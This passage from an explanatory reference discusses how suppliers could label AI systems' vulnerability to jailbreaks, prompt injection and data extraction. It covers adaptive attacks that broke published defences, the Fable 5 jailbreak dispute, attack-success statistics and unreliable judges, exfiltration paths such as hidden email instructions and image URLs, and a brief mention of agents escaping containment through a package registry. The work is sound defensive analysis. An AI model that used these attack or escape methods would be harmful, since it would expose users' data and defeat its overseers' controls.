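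For most of the 12 defences, the *attack success rate* (the share of attack attempts that work) was originally reported as close to zero. On one benchmark's fixed attacks, it was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which both try to keep the model's attention on the user's own request. The reported rate on the same benchmark was 2% for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection.

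Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that propose an attack, observe how the system responds and revise the attack. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Result of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% and 98% with two methods |
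| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Succeeded in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 working attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of cases that both the participants and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

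These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks. They also gave the attackers large amounts of computing power and, in some cases, information such as a detector's confidence score. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. The results also don't mean that every current product is easy to break, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested single defences. Fable 5 combines several, and it held up in FAR.AI's tests the following year.

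Even so, the study seriously undermines any status based on a fixed list. Suppose a supplier had counted a success rate of 2% or less on the benchmark as "not affected". Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and MetaSecAlign would all have qualified, and the supplier would then have had to withdraw all three statuses although nobody had changed the defences. Under the strict definition, even one successful attack in a hundred means "affected".

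Adding the new attacks to the list would help only until someone found others, as happened in the Waterloo experiment. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

They also found that automated judges can be unreliable at telling whether an attack has succeeded, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. A supplier should do the same before publishing "affected", since the whole claim may depend on one example.

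### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Two parties can look at the same output and disagree about the status because they define success differently. This happened twice in the first weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company argued that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. It said that some of the published outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that others contained only general information available elsewhere. Outputs from another model are not evidence about Fable 5. For the outputs containing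 general information, Anthropic accepts that the model answered but disputes that the answers gave meaningful help.

The second dispute was over the Amazon report that led to the export controls. Fable 5 had found software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8 all found the flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

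Anthropic did not deny that the technique got past a filter. It said it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin". In its view, the Amazon technique was a minor jailbreak because it unlocked only requests in this margin, for which the model did routine defensive work. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and a "universal" one would unlock a wide range of them.

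Whether Fable 5 was "affected" by the Amazon technique in June therefore depends on the definition of success.

| What counts as success | Status in June | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model does something its filters were set to block | Affected | The technique got past a filter |
| The model does something harmful | Not affected, according to Anthropic | Anthropic regards the output as routine defensive work |
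| The model gives an attacker something that other widely available models cannot | Not affected, according to Anthropic's tests | Weaker models could do the same |

The definition in the last row would make a model's status depend on other companies' products. A model could change from "affected" to "not affected" because a competitor had released a better one. Anthropic uses a similar test to set its filters. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but is less concerned about the ones they can find.

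The disagreement over the fix is just as hard to settle with a single word. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", but that the model may occasionally still provide information, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. If providing that information counts as a successful attack, Fable 5 is still "affected". Otherwise, "known attack blocked" would be a fair description, but "fixed" could suggest much more.

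It is also unclear what a "case" is. The figure is evidence about the technique if Anthropic tried new variations of Amazon's prompts, but only about those prompts if it simply repeated them. It would also matter whether any variations were adaptive. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This general judgement does not establish that the Amazon technique no longer works.

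The Fable 5 model and the product that people use could have different statuses. Requests that the new filter blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Depending on Opus 4.8's own safeguards, a customer might therefore get much the same answer from the product after the fix as before. Anthropic can reasonably reply that the answer was never dangerous.

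### Five statuses based on evidence

A supplier could avoid many of these problems by publishing what its evidence supports. It may have seen the attack work, searched for a working version without finding one, confirmed that the reported examples fail, or found a reason why the attack cannot reach its target. It may also have no evidence. This reference illustrates these possibilities with five statuses, which are not part of VEX or any proposed standard.

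The examples in the table are about release 4.2 of the insurer's claims assistant and an invented attack, Attack 2026-017, which makes an assistant send a payment to the wrong person.

| Illustrative status | Example of the grounds | VEX equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Success observed | A tester got the assistant to send such a payment | Affected |
| No success observed in the stated test | Testers adapted the attack for two days, and every version failed | None |
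| Known attack blocked | Testers reran the examples from the public report, and all of them failed | None, though suppliers might be tempted to use "fixed" |
| Attack path absent | The assistant has no means of sending payments | Not affected |
| Not tested | Nobody has tried the attack on this release | None |

A status record needs a single value, so it also needs a rule for when several apply. "Success observed" should take precedence if the attack succeeded on the current configuration. A supplier should use "no success observed in the stated test" only if its testers looked for new versions of the attack. If they only reran known examples, the right value is "known attack blocked". A supplier that retrains its model after a success would go back to "not tested" until it had checked the new version.

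"Known attack blocked" resembles the VEX justification `inline_mitigations_already_exist` in referring to known attacks, but that justification also requires a protection that attackers cannot bypass. A supplier could seldom claim this for a filter, given Nasr and colleagues' results. "Known attack blocked" also resembles "fixed", but a customer who read "fixed" might assume that a reworded attack would fail too.

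"Attack path absent" is the only one of the five that covers inputs nobody has tried. It requires a fact about the system that engineers can check, such as a missing connection to the payment system. It can still be wrong if the engineers overlook a route. In the OpenAI incident, the agents left through a registry for downloading software, the one component with limited internet access. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor can contain a program only if every way out passes through it.

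VEX's "not affected" therefore applies only where there is a structural reason for it. "Fixed" has no direct counterpart, because the supplier would have to report either "known attack blocked" or "no success observed in the stated test", depending on what it had checked. "Under investigation" has no counterpart either, because it describes work in progress rather than evidence. A supplier could record separately that a test had begun.

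VEX leaves out products that have not been tested, so a customer who finds no entry cannot tell whether the supplier overlooked the attack or decided not to test for it. An explicit "not tested" status would at least show that the supplier knows about the attack and has no result.

### Would five values be too complicated?

VEX is useful because a tracker such as DefectDojo can act on a status without a person reading the explanation. With a label like "no success observed in the stated test", the insurer's head of security seems to have to find out what the test was and whether it was any good. If most AI records carried that label, she would have a long list of open alerts, which is the problem VEX was meant to solve. A supplier could instead keep the four VEX statuses and put the evidence in a justification or a note.

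Five values are few enough for a program to handle, and CycloneDX already has six. The insurer's tracker could automatically close alerts marked "attack path absent" and leave the other four kinds open, with "success observed" listed first. A tracker that did not recognise the new values could follow DefectDojo's existing rule and keep those alerts active, which is safer than closing them.

Keeping "not affected" and adding a note would be riskier than using the extra values. Many programs would read the status, close the alert and ignore the note, even if the supplier had explained there that it only reran a few known prompts. The extra values record that limitation in the status itself, where programs will read it.

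There would indeed be more open alerts, and better labels cannot prevent this. But the insurer can set its own rule for which tests it accepts. It might close an alert for its public question-and-answer page if capable testers had spent two days adapting the attack without success, but keep the same alert open for an assistant with access to customers' claims. The supplier does not know how much harm a successful attack would do in each system, so it should not decide for the insurer by publishing "not affected".

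## How much testing must stand behind a status?

Suppose testers try Attack 2026-017 on the insurer's claims assistant 300 times, and the assistant never sends a payment to the wrong person. The supplier can truthfully publish "no success observed in the stated test". How much this should reassure the insurer depends largely on how many tries a real attacker would get.

### How small risks add up

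Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
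| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A tester who made 100 attempts would usually miss an attack that works once in a thousand tries, but an attacker who scripted 1,000 attempts would probably succeed.

An *attempt budget* is the number of tries, or the amount of money and time, available to a tester or an attacker. A deployer can partly control the attacker's budget. If the insurer locks an account after five suspicious messages, an attack that works 0.1% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding per account, although a determined attacker may open many accounts.

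### What a clean test proves

Statisticians have a shortcut for tests without a single success, called the *rule of three*. After n independent attempts with no success, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from asking which rate would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For the insurer's 300 clean attempts, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. The true rate may be zero or close to 1%, and at 1% an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

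The insurer can also start from the risk it is willing to accept and calculate how much testing it needs. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 10% chance of success. The success rate per try must then be below about 0.105%, and to show that, testers need roughly 2,850 attempts that all fail. For an attacker with 1,000 tries, they need about 28,500. This level of assurance therefore takes about 28 times as many test attempts as the attacker has tries.

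### Why two auditors can disagree

A fixed threshold can give different results for the same system. Suppose a standard avoids these calculations by calling a system "affected" if any of 100 attempts succeeds. If the true success rate is 0.5%, the test would flag the system 39% of the time, and two auditors who each ran it once would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.39 × 0.61).

| True success rate | Chance that the test flags the system | Chance that two auditors disagree |
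|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 48% |
| 1% | 63% | 46% |
| 5% | 99% | 1% |

Requiring 1,000 attempts would mostly shift the problem to systems with lower rates. The auditors would nearly always agree about a system with a rate of 0.5%, but would disagree half the time about one with a rate of 0.07%.

The evidence-based statuses from the previous section work better here. One auditor would report "success observed" and the other "no success observed in the stated test", and both would be correct. Their counts, one success in 100 and none in 100, are also compatible. A reader with both counts could combine them into one success in 200, for a status of "success observed".

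A threshold also gives suppliers a reason to repeat a test until they pass. If attacks on a supplier's system succeed 0.5% of the time, the system has a 61% chance of passing the 100-attempt test the first time. If the supplier can run the test five times and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 99%.

### The same average can hide different systems

Suppose testers attack two assistants with the same 100 wordings of one technique. On assistant A, one wording works every time and the other 99 never do. On assistant B, every wording works 1% of the time. The average success rate is 1% for both.

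| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the best wording | 100% | 1% |
| Share of wordings that work more than half the time | 1% | 0% |
| Chance of a success if an attacker tries every wording once | 100% | 63% |
| Chance of a success if an attacker picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times | 1% | 63% |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, have names for the first three rows: worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk. If wording i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the aggregate risk is:

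1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Assistant A is more dangerous once somebody publishes the wording that works, because anyone can copy it. Assistant A is also easier to diagnose, because the supplier can reproduce the attack on the first try.

On assistant B, a published example would nearly always fail. A supplier that reran it ten times would see ten failures 90% of the time, and could publish "known attack blocked" without having changed anything. It would need about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work again. So that status needs a number of attempts behind it, even for a known prompt.

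Benchmarks often miss this difference. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) points out that the usual scoring treats a prompt that works once in ten attempts the same as one that works all ten times. The paper proposes counting only prompts that succeed every time. That would identify assistant A's dangerous wording but would define "affected" poorly, because assistant B would count as unaffected even though an attacker needs only one success.

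### What happens when researchers repeat attacks

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) showed how much an attacker can gain by making many varied attempts. The *attack success rate* in this kind of study usually means the share of harmful requests that the attacker gets through at least once, not the share of individual attempts that work. It rose with the number of attempts, N, along a fairly regular curve:

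−log(attack success rate) = aN^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. The researchers fitted them to early results and could then forecast later results with a tenth of the samples. But *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the exponent drifts as N increases, so the curve may not extend reliably to much larger budgets.

Repetition can matter even without a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. When they sent each request once, none of their three automated judges counted any answer as a success. When they sent each one 100 times, unchanged, the strictest judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. They used the default randomness setting of the software that ran the model, so an ordinary user could have got the same results.

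These studies also show problems with the simple formula, one of which is that the attempts may not really be separate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this in their own experiment. They had sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off, so they had in effect made one attempt and copied it. They switched the randomness on and reran everything. To check for this problem, they suggest dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of attempts. A result near 1 suggests that the attempts were different. A low result is a warning but not proof of a mistake, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same standard refusal each time.

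Another problem is that some requests get through much more easily than others. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on the same model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful tasks. The first defence stopped 99.8% of attempts but let at least one through on 12 tasks. The second stopped only 95.6% but failed on just 10 tasks. If every task had carried the same risk, the formula would have predicted about 18 failed tasks for the first defence and 99 for the second. Most likely, the second defence's failures were concentrated in a few tasks, as assistant A's were.

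Calculating a separate rate for each request doesn't solve the problem either. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and tried to predict what share of the requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Putting each request's observed rate into the formula gave predictions that were off by 12.04 percentage points on average. This method treats any request that failed all 100 times as impossible, although some of these requests would succeed with more attempts.

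Feng and colleagues instead estimated how the success rates were spread across all the requests, which reduced the average error to 1.66 points. Their main formula starts from the success rate after n attempts, ASR(n), and predicts the rate after a larger number N:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

The spread determines α. Suppose an attacker gets 60% of requests through within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. With ten times as many attempts, the remaining 40% shrinks by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, to 16%. The predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is therefore 84%.

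The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one of Feng and colleagues' attacks succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the 15th. A supplier that tested each attack only once would have prioritized the wrong one.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

A developer may receive billions of messages a day, far more than it can test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate rare failures from a much smaller test. They measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even if the model almost always refused it. They then used the ten highest probabilities to project how high the top one would be in a larger set of queries.

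The projection relies on the best query's success rate rising in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose the best of 100 queries works once in 10⁴ attempts, and the best of 1,000 works once in 10³. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 queries will work once in 10^2.25 attempts, or about 1 in 180, and the best of 100,000 about 1 in 50.

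Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is impressive for failures that a normal test would miss, but it is a wide margin of error for a status. If the forecast is 0.1%, the true rate could be 1%, which would raise the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts from 10% to 63%.

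Most of the experiments also used the model's internal word probabilities to calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer, and an outside auditor of a closed model may not have access to those probabilities. The method and the rule of three both assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, so neither covers adaptive attacks.

### When the judge is wrong

The insurer's payment log shows whether Attack 2026-017 worked. For a jailbreak, somebody has to read the answers and decide which ones count as successful attacks. Testers who collect thousands of answers usually leave this to an automated judge, often another language model.

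Judges can disagree widely. In the experiment with 50 repeated requests, Nguyen and colleagues' three judges put the success rate at 100%, 80% and 50%. The judge that gave 100% only looked for phrases typical of a refusal, so it counted nonsense as a success. One of the researchers read the answers and, without formal criteria, put the rate at about 42%. In another test, which used translated requests, the refusal-phrase judge reported 96.0% success and the strictest judge 2.7%. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers examined only translated the request back into English.

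Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues counted 67 of 100 tasks as successful in one test, but only 24 when they required an answer with specific, usable details. Judges also make plain mistakes. The *sensitivity* of a judge is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its *specificity* is the share of real failures that it recognises. The success rate it reports is:

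reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a jailbreak works on the homework tutor in 5 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. On average, the judge will catch 4 or 5 of the real successes but wrongly flag about 10 of the 995 failures. The reported rate will be about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers will be false alarms.

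*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for reversing this error:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the tutor, this gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005, or 0.5%, as it should. In practice, the tester has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, and a small error in these estimates can change the result a lot. An estimated specificity of 99.5% would give a corrected rate of about 1.06%, while an estimate of 98.5% would give a negative rate, which is impossible.

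Even good judges are not accurate enough to eliminate this problem. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.27% accuracy for its judge on its own benchmark. An error rate of nearly 3% may be acceptable if half of all attacks succeed, but not if the tester is looking for one success in 200.

When successes are rare, testers can check every flagged answer by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did. The tutor's tester would have only 14 or 15 to read. Checking them removes false alarms but doesn't find the successes the judge missed, which are among the almost 1,000 unflagged answers. If the judge recognises only half of all successes, finding none in 300 attempts supports an upper bound of about 2% on the success rate, not 1%.

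False alarms are most harmful when a single successful attack decides the status. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly report a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each, assuming its mistakes are independent. After 100 attempts, the figure is 63%, so most completely safe systems would fail the threshold test described earlier. Some benchmarks have good reason to accept extra false alarms. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that MLCommons tuned to avoid passing harmful answers as safe.

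A judge can even give different verdicts on the same attack. Monteuuis and colleagues had judges assess each attack ten times and counted an attack as successful only if the judge rated it harmful every time. With the judge's randomness turned up, one attack's success rate fell from 86% to 32%. The test used only ten prompts, so the exact figures mean little. Switching the randomness off made the verdicts consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

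Using several judges helps show how much a result depends on the choice of judge. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that some attacks' success rates dropped substantially when three judges had to agree. Uncorrected judge scores can also mislead comparisons between systems. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that these scores produced many differences that did not exist.

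### The facts a reader needs

A customer can interpret a status based on testing only if the supplier also provides:

- the number of attempts and successes, broken down by request and by wording;
- how the attempts differed, including any repeats, the model's randomness settings and whether the testers adapted the attack;
- when the testers stopped, and the results of any other tests on the same release;
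- what counted as a success, who or what judged it, how often the judge makes mistakes and whether people checked the results;
- the exact configuration and the date of the test.

An auditor needs more detail to check these facts. Goel and colleagues recommend keeping the judge's configuration and a log of every prompt and answer, which would let an auditor rejudge the same answers without repeating the attack.

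The breakdown by wording can change the conclusion. Suppose the insurer's supplier reports no success in 3,000 attempts, with 300 wordings sent ten times each. If every wording carries a similar risk, the success rate is probably below 0.1%, and an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 10% chance of success. But if each wording either always works or never does, the repeats add no information and the supplier has tested only 300 cases. As many as 1% of all possible wordings might then work every time, and an attacker who tried 100 new ones could have a 63% chance of finding one that works.

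## How do jailbreaks, prompt injection and data extraction differ?

A supplier needs thousands of failed attempts to show that an attack rarely works, but sometimes one fact about the system makes the testing unnecessary. If the claims assistant cannot send payments, the supplier doesn't need to test Attack 2026-017 on it. Such facts are often available for prompt injection but seldom for jailbreaks. For data extraction, their availability depends on where the system holds the data.

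McHugh distinguishes *alignment bypass*, where an attacker gets a model to do something it would normally refuse to do, from *capability abuse*, where the attacker gets it to use permissions it already has, so there is no refusal to overcome. Most jailbreaks are alignment bypass. EchoLeak was mainly capability abuse, because Copilot had permission to read the data it leaked. An engineer can remove a permission and confirm that it is gone, but cannot do the same with a model's ability to write a forbidden answer.

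### A jailbreak needs a rule to break

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked four commercial models to continue the opening of a copyrighted novel word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers jailbroke them. The copyright problem was the same for all four, but a buyer who looked only at jailbreaks might have concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 were safer, because neither had needed one.

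A jailbreak's status therefore depends on which rule is applied, and the developer and the deployer may have different rules. The homework tutor breaks its supplier's rule when it writes a whole essay, but the company that developed the underlying model probably doesn't object to essays. The supplier could publish "success observed" while the developer truthfully said that nobody had jailbroken its model. A status record would have to identify the rule as well as the technique.

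It would also have to identify the kind of harm. Developers often build separate filters for areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a filter trained to detect malware requests may miss a question about a pathogen, so the same technique could have the status "known attack blocked" for one area and "success observed" for another.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A *narrow* jailbreak works for one forbidden request or a small group of similar ones. A *universal* jailbreak works for most of the requests that the safeguards should block. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker can reuse one across the many steps of a complicated crime. Someone with a narrow jailbreak might get help with one step and then have to find another jailbreak for the next.

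A tester can measure how universal a jailbreak is by trying it on a list of forbidden requests:

coverage = requests that the jailbreak unlocks / requests tried

Suppose the tutor's supplier has a list of 40 assignments that the tutor must not write. One trick gets it to write two of them, both about Shakespeare, and another gets it to write 37. Both tricks have the status "success observed", but the supplier would probably take the tutor offline only for the second.

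Coverage also affects how the supplier tests a fix. After adding a filter against the second trick, the supplier has to try all 40 assignments again, because the filter might stop 34 of the 37 and miss the other three. The status would still be "success observed", although the tutor would be much safer. A record that included coverage before and after the fix would show the improvement.

"Universal" refers to the range of requests a jailbreak works on, not the range of models. McHugh cites a study in which hiding a request inside another task, such as continuing a story, often succeeded on GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 but not on Meta's Llama 2 chat models. These models are obsolete, but the result shows that a jailbreak's success on one model does not establish whether another is vulnerable.

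### Filters and open weights

A supplier can change a jailbreak's status without changing the model. In response to the Amazon report, for example, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. Such a filter works only on requests that pass through it, so two companies that use the same model snapshot through different hosts may have different statuses on the same day.

Ahmed and colleagues saw a filter and a model behave differently in experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model never refused to continue a book, but in early runs the service began returning empty replies after a while, with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. They then found settings that largely avoided these empty replies. A vulnerability status for that service would have needed to specify the settings as well as the model.

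Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. The model keeps its refusal training, but users can undo that through *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples removed a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken them too.

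A developer therefore can't publish a reassuring jailbreak status that covers everyone who has a copy of the model, but a deployer can still publish one for its own product. If the insurer runs an open-weight model on its own servers, its customers can send messages to the model but can't retrain it or switch off the filters. The insurer would have to publish that status itself, because the developer doesn't know which filters the insurer uses.

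Anyone with access to a system can show that a jailbreak works on it. The status "no success observed in the stated test" should come from someone who knows which model and filters were running, usually the developer for its own service and the deployer for the finished product. "Attack path absent" almost never applies to jailbreaks. It would apply to a product that can only choose from a list of approved replies, because that product cannot write malware whatever the user types, but few people would pay for a homework tutor with that restriction.

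### Why prompt injection is not like SQL injection

Websites can prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the customer's text separately. Most websites took a long time to adopt such protections. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them, and are now rare.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect such a cure. A language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as a single stretch of text, and predicts what comes next. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment tool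 to approve it, and the model scoring the CV has no built-in way of knowing that the line is only material to assess.

Developers can train a model to prioritize their own instructions, or label the outside text. David C thinks these methods are useful for making attacks harder, but they do not create a real boundary inside the model. He is also wary of filters that look for known phrases and of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

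David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program with special permissions that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that they cannot fully fix a language model, so they should limit what it can do when someone tricks it. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

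His argument is based on how current models work, and he claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. The adaptive attacks that broke Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign support his argument, because both defenses tried to make a model distinguish instructions from data. David C rejects the comparison NVIDIA uses to argue against CVEs for models, but like NVIDIA, he advises changing the application.

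### An email assistant with one part removed

Suppose the insurer gives its claims staff an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the mailbox and sends replies. In an invented attack, Attack 2026-031, an outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant responds by sending him other customers' medical reports. The attack needs three things at once:

attack path = untrusted input AND private data AND an outgoing channel

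The assistant has all three, so it has to rely on the model and its filters to resist the attack. If the insurer removes any of the three, it can publish "attack path absent" for Attack 2026-031 without testing any emails.

| Part removed | How the insurer could remove it | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads only text that employees wrote, and skips anything they forward or quote | Take over an employee's account |
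| Private data | The assistant can see only the message it is answering | Make it send a rude or misleading reply |
| Outgoing channel | The assistant shows plain text to the employee and cannot send anything or load anything from the internet | Plant a false claim in a summary |

The last column shows why the status must name the attack. An assistant with no outgoing channel cannot send medical reports to a stranger, but it can still give an employee a false summary. McHugh notes that some injections do not need to return anything to the attacker, such as those that delete data or get a security tool to declare a malicious program safe.

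The insurer also has to find every outgoing channel. An assistant that cannot send messages can still leak data if it can display a picture from a web address, because the address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the website. McHugh's other examples include posts on shared websites and links that a user clicks. A list of approved destinations can also fail, as when EchoLeak sent data through one of Microsoft's own services, which Copilot's protections allowed.

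Shared memory can undo the insurer's separation of outside email from private data. The insurer might have the assistant read outside email in one session, without access to the mailbox, and search the mailbox in another. If both sessions share a memory, the assistant could save an instruction from the email in the first session and follow it in the second, when it has access to private data.

Something other than the model must also be able to enforce the restrictions. Forbidding the assistant to send medical reports in the system prompt does not remove its ability to send them, since a successful injection would override the instruction. The mail server has to reject the message. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be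 able to search the insurer's mailbox, because the stranger cannot.

A status based on system design lasts longer than one based on testing. If the developer replaces the model, the assistant still cannot send mail, so the status still holds. It stops holding when somebody adds a tool or data source, which the insurer can control. The developer could not publish this status because it does not know which tools the insurer has connected. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft knows both the model and the tools.

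Many businesses want an assistant with all three parts, since replying to customers is most of the job, so "no success observed in the stated test" is the best status the insurer could honestly publish for one. The insurer could lower the remaining risk by having an employee approve every message. David C also recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal them. Logs would also help determine the status, since it is much easier to establish whether the assistant sent a medical report than whether an answer was harmful enough to count as a jailbreak.

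### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Another approach keeps all three parts and controls how information moves between them. David C cites CaMeL, an early design of this kind published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, and a later paper by some of the same researchers that describes architectures for different situations.

Suppose an employee tells the email assistant, "Send the repair estimate to the address in Tom's last email." CaMeL would handle this in four steps:

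1. A model that sees only the employee's request writes a plan as a short program: find Tom's last email, take the address from it, find the estimate and send it.
2. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads Tom's email and returns the address.
3. The software that runs the plan labels each piece of data with its origin, so the address carries a label showing that it came from an outside email.
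4. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against the insurer's policy, which might forbid sending customers' documents to an address from an outside email unless the employee approves.

Instructions hidden in Tom's email cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read the email. But they can still change the data. If somebody has tampered with the email, the second model may return the attacker's address, and only the policy check in the last step can stop the estimate from going there.

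*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which discusses how businesses could use the design, compares it with *sandboxing*, where software runs in an isolated environment with limited permissions. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the model send out sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL checks each tool use individually, including where the data came from. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so the insurer could use CaMeL with a closed model that it cannot retrain.

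The guarantee has technical limits. CaMeL's plans use a restricted version of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that it still has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. For example, an error can change which step the program runs next. The paper suggests using a language designed for such proofs.

This approach also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to write the policies, and employees may start approving everything if the assistant asks too often. Some requests don't suit a fixed plan, such as "do whatever Tom asks in his email", because the employee wants the assistant to take instructions from the email. A deployer would need to know both how many attacks the assistant stops and how many ordinary tasks it can still complete.

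A supplier that used such a design could publish "attack path absent" for an injection that has to add a step to the plan. It could publish the same status for an injection that only changes an address or an amount only if the policy ruled out that result. The design would not protect against an injection that puts a false sentence in a summary.

### Three kinds of data to extract

An AI system can reveal data from three places, and each has its own remedy.

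| Data | Where the system holds it | How to remove the danger | Who can state the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In the model's parameters | Train a model without it | Developer |
| System prompt | In the text that the model receives with every request | Take the secret out of the prompt | Deployer |
| User data | In conversations, documents and search results that the system passes to the model | Stop the system from fetching it for the wrong person | Deployer |

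The last two rows resemble the email assistant. If the insurer's settlement limits are in the system prompt, a customer may get the assistant to repeat them. The insurer can move the limits to the payment software, which checks each claim without showing the limit to the model. If the database returns only the claims of the customer who has logged in, no wording can get the assistant to reveal another customer's claim. In both cases the insurer can publish "attack path absent".

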